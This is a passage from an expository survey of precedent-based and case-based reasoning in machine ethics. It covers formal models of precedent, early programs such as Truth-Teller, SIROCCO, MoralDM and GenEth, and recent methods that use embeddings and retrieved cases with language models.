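Suppose the committee considers M and escalates because of the sedative. The new decision distinguishes P and adds to the ranking, since {e3} now outranks {r1, r2, r3} and all its subsets. In effect, P's rule changes from "respect the refusal if the patient can explain it" to "respect the refusal if the patient can explain it and has not just started a sedative". The change satisfies both conditions that Paulo took from Raz, because the new rule adds one condition to the old one and still justifies the decision in P.

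The wording of the reason determines how far the change reaches. A later patient, for example, can explain the choice, has refused the drug before, has just started a sedative and will be alone until morning (r1, r2, e3, e4). If the committee gave e3 as its reason in M, the robot must escalate. If it gave e1 and e3 together, the robot may escalate or not, because this patient's illness is not serious.

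Raz's conditions also allowed a doctor to distinguish an earlier case because the first patient was under 40. A doctor cannot do that here, because age is not among the ten factors. The designers, not the logic, excluded age when they wrote the list, and so supplied the norm of relevance that Beauchamp thinks every analogy needs. They also assumed that each factor always favors the same side, which particularists like Dancy deny. A history of refusing a drug usually suggests a settled wish, but in a patient with untreated depression it might be a reason to call someone.

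A long list of factors makes it too easy to distinguish a new case from precedents. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors in trade secrets law allow 2²⁶ (about 67 million) combinations, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference. The paper proposes dividing the case into issues, such as whether the plaintiff took adequate security measures, and applying precedents to each issue separately. Fewer than 150 precedents would then settle every combination, even under the result model.

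### When the precedents contradict each other

Horty's original test assumes that past decisions are consistent. If they aren't, the collection stays inconsistent whatever is decided next, so the test permits no new decision. Under the result model, two conflicting precedents can force opposite verdicts on the same new case, as an example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows.

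Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision need only avoid adding contradictions. Suppose that the night staff escalated a case Q, with factors r1, e1 and e4, because the illness was serious (e1). P ranks {r1} above {e1}, while Q ranks {e1} above {r1}. A new patient has factors r1, r2, e1 and e4. Escalating because of e1 alone would rank it above r1 and r2 together. This would contradict P in a way that Q did not, so it is forbidden. Escalating because of both e1 and e4 is permitted, since no precedent ranks that pair below anything. The robot may also respect the refusal if it relies on both r1 and r2.

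Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted, so the precedents never require both verdicts at once. Checking a proposed verdict by comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ comparisons, with *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other. Canavotto's shortcut uses only the stored cases and needs at most *p* + 2*q* comparisons, where *p* cases went against the proposed verdict and *q* went for it. With 50 of each, that is at most 150. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, add a way to explain the resulting decisions as exchanges of arguments.

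This method limits the effect of a contradiction between past decisions but doesn't resolve it. The robot must escalate for any later patient with exactly the factors in Q and respect the refusal of any with exactly those in P, so it will repeat the mistake of whichever team was wrong.

### From law to machine ethics

Canavotto, Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit have proposed using the reason model to give machines moral standards. Canavotto summarises the idea in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, the report of a 2023 seminar, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues. In common law, many judges build up norms piece by piece, each responding to the circumstances of one case. The three researchers want machines to acquire norms in the same way, and suggest a robot childminder as an application.

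Suppose one parent lets a tired child stay up because a grandparent is visiting. The robot now ranks the visit above tiredness. During another visit, the other parent sends the child to bed because the child is ill, so the robot now ranks illness above a visit. If someone later tells the robot to send the child to bed during a visit only because the child is tired, it can report the conflict with the first decision before accepting the instruction. Neither parent had to write a complete list of priorities. This is an advantage over a utility function, whose designer would have to put numbers on all three considerations at the start. But somebody still has to supply the factors, and the parents have to give honest reasons.

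*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) sets out a framework for judicial decisions, first presented in 2025, that relaxes some of these assumptions. Each case contains its own small set of rules, which determine the parties' obligations and permissions. A rule can specify who owes an obligation to whom, for example that a buyer must pay a seller if the contract is not void. The rules also determine which side a fact supports, so nobody has to decide that in advance. With such rules, a care robot could count a patient's history of refusals differently if the patient is depressed.

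A second layer of the framework decides a new case by finding the stored case most similar to it, counting the facts and obligations on which the two agree. If equally similar cases point in opposite directions, the one with higher priority prevails, for example because it came from a higher court. If no priority settles the conflict, the new case stays undecided. Rotolo and colleagues thus reintroduce a similarity score, along with the question of why each agreement should count equally. Ethics also has no obvious equivalent of a supreme court, though a hospital could give its ethics committee's decisions priority over those of the night staff.

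Precedential constraint can also be used to check systems that learn from data. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) use it to analyse how machine-learning systems draw, or should draw, on their training examples. If a system respected a patient's refusal of a vital drug but called the nurse when the same patient refused a sleeping pill, the result model would reveal the inconsistency but not which decision was wrong.

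### Whether moral precedents should bind

Courts have reasons to follow even a mistaken precedent. People plan around past decisions, and a judge who ignores them takes over a power that belongs to higher courts or the legislature. Some of this applies in a hospital, where patients and staff benefit from knowing what the robot will do. But a moral verdict does not become right because somebody reached it. If the committee was wrong to respect the refusal in P, doing the same with the next patient harms another person.

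*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, an abstract on the website of Ruhr University Bochum, proposes a model in which moral precedents are not strictly binding. The model uses precedents to generate defeasible arguments, which hold unless something defeats them. It then determines which arguments a rational person should accept, using a method in the style of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In Dung's approach, arguments can attack one another, and an acceptable set of arguments contains no internal attacks and answers every attack from outside.

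For instance, P supports a presumptive argument for respecting the refusal in L. A nurse objects that the committee misread the patient's notes in P, so P should not guide any later decision. This objection defeats the argument from P. If the committee's minutes show that it read the notes correctly, they defeat the objection and restore the original argument. Horty's strict test cannot take the nurse's objection into account, because it checks only whether a decision is consistent with the stored ones.

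However, the abstract overstates the contrast with law. *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) had already expressed legal arguments from precedent as defeasible rules, and HYPO was producing arguments and counterarguments in the 1980s. Lawyers, too, need to argue about whether a precedent applies. Ethics also needs a way to argue that a precedent was wrong from the start.

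Treating precedents as evidence explains why they still deserve some weight. Suppose the committee's verdicts are right 90% of the time. If respecting the refusal was right in P, and the factors point the way the designers think, then it is also right in K, where the case for respecting it is at least as strong. So P alone makes it at least 90% likely that respect is right in K. The inference to L also depends on the stated reason. If the committee identifies a sufficient reason in 80% of the cases it gets right, P guarantees only a 72% probability that respect is right in L. The reason model treats K and L as equally settled, but a robot that regarded precedents as evidence should be more willing to depart from the precedent in L.

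The stored cases may help to identify mistaken precedents. Prakken's measure of authoritativeness considers all the cases at least as strong for the winning side as a given precedent and calculates the share that were decided the same way. If only five of 20 such cases were, the precedent scores 0.25 and should be reviewed. But the measure can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. A hospital that had always overruled patients with memory trouble would have highly authoritative precedents for doing so.

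If the robot could decide for itself when a precedent is wrong, it would need some other moral standard to judge by, which would remove much of the point of giving it settled cases. A more sensible arrangement is for precedents to bind the robot but not its supervisors. The robot follows a precedent even when it objects, and reports the objection to a supervising committee, which can overrule the precedent.

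Deleting a precedent is not enough to overrule it. Suppose the robot respected the refusal in L because P required it, and then stored L as a new precedent with r1 as the reason. When the committee deletes P, L still ranks {r1} above {e1, e2}, as P did, so the robot is still bound by the mistake. The designers therefore have to record which decisions depended on which precedents, or store only cases that people have judged themselves.

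## Early programs that compared ethical cases

Kevin Ashley also helped bring case-based programs from law into ethics. In the 1990s he and Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, built a program that compared ethical dilemmas much as HYPO compared trade secrets cases. Over the next twenty years, McLaren and others tried further uses for settled cases, such as retrieving them for a human reader, copying their verdicts or deriving a general principle from them.

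### Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. Its input for each case is a structured description rather than a story. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) explains that this description lists who might tell the truth, who would hear it and who else it would affect. It also gives the relationships between these people (the program has about 80 kinds), the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

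In the main example, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that Victor has never handled. Should he tell the client? Terry coaches a little league team and discovers that the star player is three months too old. The program compares the two cases in four phases:

1. *Alignment.* It matches reasons across the cases. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and the other teams' right to a game played by the rules both count as fairness. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart.
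2. *Qualification.* It labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether a principle supports it, and whether it benefits someone else. Fairness is stronger for Victor, because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the opposing teams.
3. *Marshaling.* It selects the similarities and differences worth presenting.
4. *Interpretation.* It turns the selection into English.

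The resulting text describes the dilemmas as similar, then gives reasons for thinking that each person has the stronger grounds for honesty. Victor's client trusts him. In Terry's case, children are watching, the advantage from keeping quiet is probably small, and all the reasons for honesty are principled and unselfish. When the program compares Victor with Josh, who must decide how to answer a murderer asking for an ex-wife's address, the text starts with the threat to her life and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare.

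Truth-Teller ranks one reason above another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of the other labels and behind on none. Like HYPO's ranking of precedents, this avoids weights. But one of Victor's reasons for telling the truth is that it might earn the client's goodwill, and because this motive is selfish, the program treats the argument for honesty as weaker in his case than in Terry's. That seems to be a mistake, since the client has the same right to know whether or not Victor gains. In the result model of precedent, an extra factor for one side can never weaken that side.

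Five ethicists graded the program's work from 1 to 10, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. They first graded 20 texts about randomly chosen pairs of cases, mixed with one text by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. They knew that a computer had produced some of the texts but not which ones. They then graded as a set five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases.

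| Average grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five comparisons with Victor's case | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of Truth-Teller's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three scales. The comparison is rough because there were only two human texts, and they concerned different pairs of cases. One of the graders, Carson Strong, was also the ethicist whose casuistic procedure had partly inspired the program. The graders complained that the program's texts never included "what if" questions, and some doubted its more abstract matches. One questioned why professional status and financial gain should both count as "producing benefit".

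### SIROCCO

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, takes an engineering case and retrieves past cases and provisions of the professional code that might be relevant to it. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes it as a tool to help engineers and students analyse new cases. The past cases were decided by an engineering ethics board, which publishes its reasoning along with its decisions.

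The board's reasoning matters because a principle such as "hold public safety paramount" is too abstract for anyone to deduce what it requires. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, observed that experts get round this by linking the principle to particular facts when they explain a decision. A collection of such links in effect defines the principle by its applications. If a board applies the safety principle to an engineer who kept quiet about a cracked beam at a client's request, the link between the principle and those facts can help SIROCCO retrieve the principle for an engineer who conceals a gas leak.

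McLaren tested the idea by removing the links from a copy of the program. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO also recorded the order of events, since it can matter whether an engineer learned of a danger before or after signing a report. But McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, found that this information did not improve retrieval.

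### Why McLaren's programs gave no verdicts

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO leave the decision to a person. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren distinguishes supporting human ethical reasoning from replacing it, and explains why any ethical reasoning is hard to program. Ethical principles are poorly suited to formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and programming any of them requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People's own moral premises are varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion.

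These difficulties matter less when the program only gives advice, because an engineer can ignore an irrelevant precedent. A machine that acts on its own verdict may harm someone before anybody notices the mistake. But the care robot may be alone with the patient, with nobody to advise. McLaren's tests also measured whether comparisons were reasonable and retrieved cases were relevant, and letting a machine make its own decisions would require stronger evidence than that.

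### MoralDM

MoralDM, built at Northwestern University, does reach decisions. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, wanted it to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the one participants gave. In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it.

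The researchers first rewrite a scenario in simplified English. With some human help, a language program then translates it into logical statements. Two modules process these statements in parallel.

The first module, which uses rules, scores diverting the convoy at 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) and doing nothing at −900. If no "sacred value" (one that people refuse to trade off) is at stake, it picks the higher score. If one is at stake, it picks the higher score only when the scores differ greatly, and otherwise avoids violating the value. To imitate people's reluctance to kill, the module becomes less sensitive to numbers when a sacred value is involved. Dehghani and colleagues report that it therefore treats 900 and −900 as close and does nothing. However, their printed formula does not give this result. Even at its least sensitive setting, it counts these scores as close only if they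 differ by at most 900, and they differ by 1,800.

The second module uses structure mapping to compare the scenario with every solved one. It discards weak matches and those in which the scores compare differently than they do in the new scenario, then copies the decision that most of the remaining cases support. For the convoy, it finds a scenario about moving road-safety funds to an area where they would save more lives. MoralDM follows the rules if the modules disagree, and if only one module produces an answer, it uses that answer.

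MoralDM matched the participants on all eight scenarios in one test, although its analogy module failed on three, one of them because no solved cases were stored yet. On another 12 scenarios, it got 11 right. The rules alone solved eight of these and analogy alone solved 11, so the rules added nothing in that test. In a third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues ran the analogy module on its own with 254 different libraries of stored cases. The module gave more correct answers with larger libraries because it left fewer scenarios unanswered. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

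### Analogy with fewer rules

In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) tested a version of MoralDM that made decisions by analogy. They used only eight scenarios because the right answer in the project's other dilemmas was always to do nothing. If those dilemmas include the 12 scenarios from 2008, a program that always did nothing would have scored 12 out of 12, higher than MoralDM.

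The eight scenarios form four pairs of easily confused cases. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. Most people think it is acceptable to throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, but not to throw a guest onto the bomb. Blass and Forbus explain this by the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as a means of doing so.

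For each scenario, they built a library from every possible selection of the other seven, so the libraries held between one and seven cases. They compared four ways of finding a match:

- *Generalizations only.* The program merges similar cases and records how often each fact occurs in them. Rare facts drop out of later comparisons.
- *Cases only.* It keeps every case separate.
- *Generalizations and cases together.*
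- *Exhaustive search.* It compares the new scenario in detail with every stored case and takes the best match. The other three methods save work by first selecting a few candidates with a quick check.

With up to four stored cases, the first three methods performed about equally well. With five to seven, generalizations alone matched exhaustive search, and both beat the other two methods. With all seven, every method except cases alone was right on all eight scenarios. The original analogy module had never exceeded 75%. Blass and Forbus suggest that merging cases removes details such as bombs and trolleys, which otherwise make the program retrieve the wrong case. Such a generalization is a prototype built from relations, so the result supports prototypes over exemplars, at least for retrieving these cases.

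The test is weaker evidence that analogy can find what matters morally. Before any comparison, rules had determined how many people each choice affected, whether it involved killing, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The program then rejected any analogy whose implications contradicted facts it already had, so it could fail only by giving no answer. The test therefore measured how often the program found a usable case after the rules had identified the relevant facts. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary, since all eight scenarios concern a single principle.

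### Guarini's neural network

In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible without giving it a measure of similarity. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences drawn from a list of 14. The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Its 24 hidden units combine each phrase with a copy of their previous activity, and a single output unit is trained to end at 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. Training went much faster when Guarini also supplied verdicts on the unfinished cases.

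Guarini trained a neural network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The activity of the network's hidden units represented each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini rotated this space so that the first axis ran in the direction in which the cases varied most, and found that this axis neatly separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. The network had thus formed a similarity space as a by-product of learning the verdicts. Peterson's method works in the opposite direction, starting from people's similarity ratings.

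A case's verdict need not match that of the group it most resembles. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but not killing for the same purpose. One of the killing cases lay in the impermissible region, yet he argues that it can count as more similar to the permissible cases, depending on the measure of distance. He discusses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread. Suppose permissible cases average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 3, while impermissible ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 5 is equally far from both averages, but it is 1.7 standard deviations from the permissible average and 5 from the impermissible one. This measure would assign a wider range of cases to whichever verdict had the more varied settled cases, even if the variety came only from how somebody collected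 them.

Guarini built the network partly to examine particularism. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini replies that the network's behaviour fits what he calls contributory standards. Under such a standard, killing always counts against an action, but its weight can vary with the rest of the case, and self-defence may outweigh it. This position lies between fixed rules and Dancy's view, and it shares with models of precedent the assumption that a given factor always favours the same side.

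The network shows that a system can follow such standards without anyone writing them down. It can't show that morality has this structure, because Guarini supplied the verdicts it learned from. If killing never counted in favour of an action in those verdicts, the network's training would not have taught it that killing could.

### GenEth

GenEth derives a principle from settled cases, and that principle then determines the decisions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed it for dialogue with ethicists (*GenEth*, 2014). They think that ethicists agree about many of the situations autonomous machines will face, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

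The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. Ethicists name the relevant features, score how far each action satisfies the corresponding duties, and say which action is better. The table gives the preferred action's score on each duty minus the other action's score.

| Case | Preferred action | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
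|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver keeps drifting out of lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
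| 5. Driver speeds for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum scores the principle requires until the principle no longer endorses any action the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes an action they preferred, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. After the first four cases, the principle prefers an action that meets any one of these conditions:

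- It does better on staying in lane by at least 1.
- It does better on avoiding collision by at least 1.
- It does no more than 1 worse on staying in lane, no more than 1 worse on autonomy and no more than 3 worse on imminent harm.

An observer can trace GenEth's principle back to the cases that produced it and see why the car acted. GenEth can also detect when two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicists then have to add a feature or use a finer scale, much as a judge distinguishes a precedent.

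But a principle that fits every settled case can still fail badly on the next one. Applied to case 6, the four-case principle leaves the driver in control, and the car hits the person, because leaving the driver in control meets the last of the three conditions and taking control meets none. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle's verdicts on new cases as provisional, and adding case 6 would force GenEth to revise the principle, but somebody would have to think of the case first.

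### Encoding the cases

People had to put a situation into the required form before any of these programs could start. Dehghani and colleagues argue for automating this work because encoding by hand takes time and expertise, and because it lets researchers choose a representation that makes a particular example come out right. But their translator could not handle eight of the 12 scenarios in their second test, so they encoded those by hand. Blass and Forbus had to add facts, such as that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. For SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley designed a limited language for describing cases and a web tool to help people use it consistently.

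Encoding a case also involves moral judgment. In case 6, both actions score the same on avoiding collision, although the car is about to hit someone. Another ethicist might reasonably give taking control a 1 on that duty and leaving the driver in control a −1. The four-case principle would then rank each action above the other, because taking control would meet the second condition and leaving the driver in control would still meet the third. Changing only the scores would thus turn a wrong verdict into a contradiction.

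A robot faces a further difficulty because it has to get its description of a situation from cameras and microphones. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, treats turning perception into inputs for an ethical program as a separate problem. For written cases, Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, describe a successor to SIROCCO in which language models encode the cases, though users still review and correct the results.

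## Learned similarity and case collections for language models

The language models in *ProEthica* turn a written case into a structured form that a program can compare with other forms. A language model can also compare two cases directly from their descriptions in plain words and produce a measure of how alike they are, without anyone choosing scales, features or relations. This saves most of the encoding that slowed down the early programs. But because nobody has decided which similarities should count, a designer has to test the model to find out which ones affect the measure.

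### Similarity from text

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them. The list is a point in a space, like the care robot's two scores, but no single number in it has an obvious meaning. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between two lists *x* and *y*:

sim(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) ÷ (|*x*| × |*y*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The numbers come from training on a large body of text. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers. *Distributional Semantics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of "cord", which ends up near "string".

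This works well for single words. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli report correlations of around .8 with people's similarity ratings, which is about as well as human raters agree with one another. *Cheaper Spaces* therefore proposes replacing the pairwise ratings that multidimensional scaling needs with ready-made spaces of this kind, and finds that some of them, but not all, approximate human judgments quickly and at low cost. This could save a lot of work, since each case needs only one embedding, however many others a program compares it with. A designer still needs a sample of human ratings to find out which spaces to trust.

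Similarity between moral cases is likely to be harder to learn than similarity between words. "The patient refuses the pill after reading the leaflet" and "the patient refuses the pill after misreading the leaflet" differ by only three letters, but they may call for different verdicts.

### Learning moral scores from similar actions

A poor measure of similarity can make a machine generalize wrongly from a correct verdict. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much this matters. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people each rated 140 pairs of actions for similarity, giving about 23 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Other people scored every action from 0 to 100 for morality and for nine further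 qualities, including fairness, honesty and difficulty.

The researchers then obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models. They computed distances between embeddings for 16 models and asked the other four, all GPT models, how related the two actions were. None came close to the human ratings, with rank correlations of .40 for GPT-4, .32 for the best embedding model and .06 for the two worst. Noise in the human ratings probably explains little of this gap, because averages of 23 ratings would have a reliability of about .9 if these raters agreed with one another as much as Verheyen and Peterson's students did. The GPT models were asked a slightly different question, though, about relatedness rather than similarity. Paying a taxi driver and refusing to pay one, for example, are closely related but not very similar.

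Wynn and colleagues gave each model's table of similarities to a simple learning program. It used kernel regression, which predicts the score of a new action from the scores of known ones:

ŷ = *k*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

Here *y* lists the known scores, *k* lists the new action's similarity to each known action, and *K* holds the similarities of the known actions to one another. The *K*⁻¹ term prevents double counting, because two nearly identical cases share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Nosofsky's exemplar rule lacked this correction, so storing a duplicate of case B changed its result.

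Suppose the program has scores for two actions, stealing a quarter (10) and paying for a coffee (90), and the similarity between the actions is 0.2. If a new action, refusing to pay for a taxi, has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.3 to the coffee, the two known scores get weights of 0.77 and 0.15, and the predicted score is 21. A similarity measure that puts too much weight on the word "pay" might give 0.4 and 0.6 instead. The prediction then rises to 52, and the program treats the action as acceptable.

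The experiment had two phases. In the first, the program made 1,000 choices, each from 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 25, and received a score after every choice. In the second, it chose among the other 25 actions and received no more feedback. A choice was bad if people had scored the action below 50. As a control, Wynn and colleagues also tried a similarity measure based only on the number of characters in each description. The results for morality were:

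| Similarity measure | Average score, first phase | Bad choices | Average score, new actions | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |

Language models that matched human similarity judgments more closely tended to make better choices among new actions. The match had a correlation of .63 with the average score and −.69 with the number of bad choices. The correlation with the average score was .77 when the researchers counted only similarities between old and new actions, and .50 when they counted only similarities among old actions, a difference they had predicted mathematically. A designer who can collect only a few human ratings should therefore use them to compare new cases with settled ones.

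In the first phase, programs with a more human-like measure of similarity earned higher average scores but made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of .14). Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices scored just under 50, while seriously bad choices became rarer. The more human-like measure also did not help programs predict how difficult new actions were, perhaps because difficulty depends on the abilities of the person doing them.

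Part of the advantage may be circular. The instructions asked people how similar two actions were without specifying moral similarity. If people rated two thefts as alike because both are wrong, the table of similarities already contained some of the moral scores that the program was meant to learn. The same doubt applies to Verheyen and Peterson's students, who may have rated cases as similar because they had already applied the same principle to both.

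In an earlier version of the study, which used only simulated scores, Wynn and colleagues called human-like similarity necessary for aligning a machine with human values. In the later version, they call it helpful but not sufficient, and the results support this weaker claim. Nine large language models also played the game directly, from a prompt listing the actions and past scores, and even the worst averaged fewer than three bad choices. The nine included GPT-4 models whose similarity ratings matched people's only moderately. These models had presumably learned a good deal about morality in training, so they needed to infer less from resemblance.

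### Retrieving settled cases into a prompt

A language model can use settled cases without any further training if a program finds the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, do this in five steps:

1. Store past cases as text with their verdicts, and compute an embedding for each.
2. Compute an embedding for the new case and retrieve the 15 closest stored cases.
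3. Show the model the new case alongside one retrieved case and its verdict, and ask whether the earlier decision is relevant. Repeat this in a separate prompt for each retrieved case.
4. Adopt the most common verdict among the cases that the model marked as relevant. In a tie, the closest case decides.
5. If the model marked none as relevant, follow the closest retrieved case.

The third step lets the model reject a precedent as relevantly different even though the embeddings placed it nearby. Separating retrieval from comparison makes sense because they may need different measures of similarity. The fifth step is harder to defend because it gives a verdict even after the model has rejected every precedent.

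Chen and Zhang compared the method with giving the model written rules. GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, had to predict whether moderators on three Reddit forums had kept or removed a comment, and how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts on a five-point scale. Cases improved accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points in four of these five tests. The difference was not statistically significant in the fifth, which used a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly towards someone. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's lenient moderation may be the reason. Cases also helped 95 human participants in the same four tests, by 16 to 23 points.

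In those four tests, the participants benefited only when the precedents were binding. After marking the relevant cases, they also gave their own verdicts, which were free to differ from the precedents but were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. On the forum about bad behaviour, however, free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. So binding precedents are not always the better choice, even for predicting what a community will decide.

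The design of the comparison also favours cases over rules. The correct answer was whatever the moderators or raters had decided, and the stored cases recorded decisions from the same sources. A forum's published rules contain much less information about its moderators' habits. In the toxicity tests, both groups got the same list of rules, so the rules could not reflect any difference between the groups, while the cases included each group's own ratings. The study is good evidence that precedents help a model predict a community's decisions. However, if the moderators had been unfair to newcomers, a model that followed their precedents would have scored well by repeating that unfairness.

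The prompt defines an earlier decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, but as Goodman pointed out, any two things have some similarities. The model also sees the earlier verdict before judging relevance. If it is already likely to remove the new comment, it can mark earlier removals as relevant and ignore the other decisions. Hiding the verdicts until after the third step would make this harder.

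### Building a stock of cases

Moderators leave a record of their decisions, but no comparable record exists for most of the questions that people ask a chatbot. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build one, using legal advice as their example:

1. *Seed cases.* The researchers collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should include.
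2. *Dimensions.* Twenty legal experts discussed the questions in six workshops. They considered five kinds of answer: a warning about the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. They then explained what their choice of answer depended on. For the game company, this included where it operated, whether any users were minors and whether its advertisers also collected data.
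3. *Variations.* GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it produced one version in which they collect no data, one in which they collect it separately and one in which they share it with the company.
4. *Public judgments.* Crowd workers rate each kind of answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the generated cases.

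The workshops produce a written standard for which features of a case are relevant, which an embedding does not provide. The case variations then test that standard. If people prefer specific advice in one version of a case and a refusal in the next, the dimension that changed probably matters. Casuists do something similar when they alter the circumstances of a paradigm case one by one.

However, GPT-4's variations are not perfectly controlled. In one version, the terms of service state that the company sells data, and in another the company communicates this clearly. The experts had listed the wording of the terms of service as a separate dimension, so a difference in people's ratings might have nothing to do with the advertisers.

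Feng and colleagues see the repository as a complement to written principles. One advantage is that developers can use the same repository with different models, since it is not trained into any of them. When a new question has no close precedent, the researchers would add it as a case and collect judgments on it. But the paper describes a process and does not test whether a model gives better advice with the repository than without it. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments. An average rating of 3 could mean that everyone finds an answer tolerable or that half the raters reject it, and only the first would come close to settling the case.

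### Storing values instead of verdicts

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose storing values, each linked to the contexts where it applies. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. A chatbot collects these values by interviewing people about a question someone might ask an AI model, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It writes each person's answer on a "values card". One participant wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any agenda, and another wanted to help her find people in her life with more experience.

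Other participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser in that context. A value is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other one, perhaps because it already covers what was important there. The result is a moral graph, made up of entries of the form

(context, value 1, value 2)

where value 2 is the wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% of participants felt well represented. The same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often rose to the top, although nobody had given these women any special status.

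Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage over case law, which they think requires someone to name the experts in advance. That is a fair description of Feng and colleagues' workshops, but it fits Case Law Grounding less well, since ordinary raters supplied the toxicity verdicts.

A moral graph records what made an answer good, so it can guide answers to questions that no stored verdict covers. But a model still has to work out what encouraging the girl to make her own choice requires, much as Peterson's method leaves open what counts as a reasonable precaution. It also has to decide which stored context a new question belongs to, which is another judgment of resemblance. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how well a model would do either.

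The trial also gives better evidence that people accept the procedure than that it leads them to wise choices. People can find a procedure fair and still choose the worse of two values. Acceptance may be enough for a company that needs public consent, but a settled case needs a verdict that people have good reason to think is right.

### Principles with worked examples

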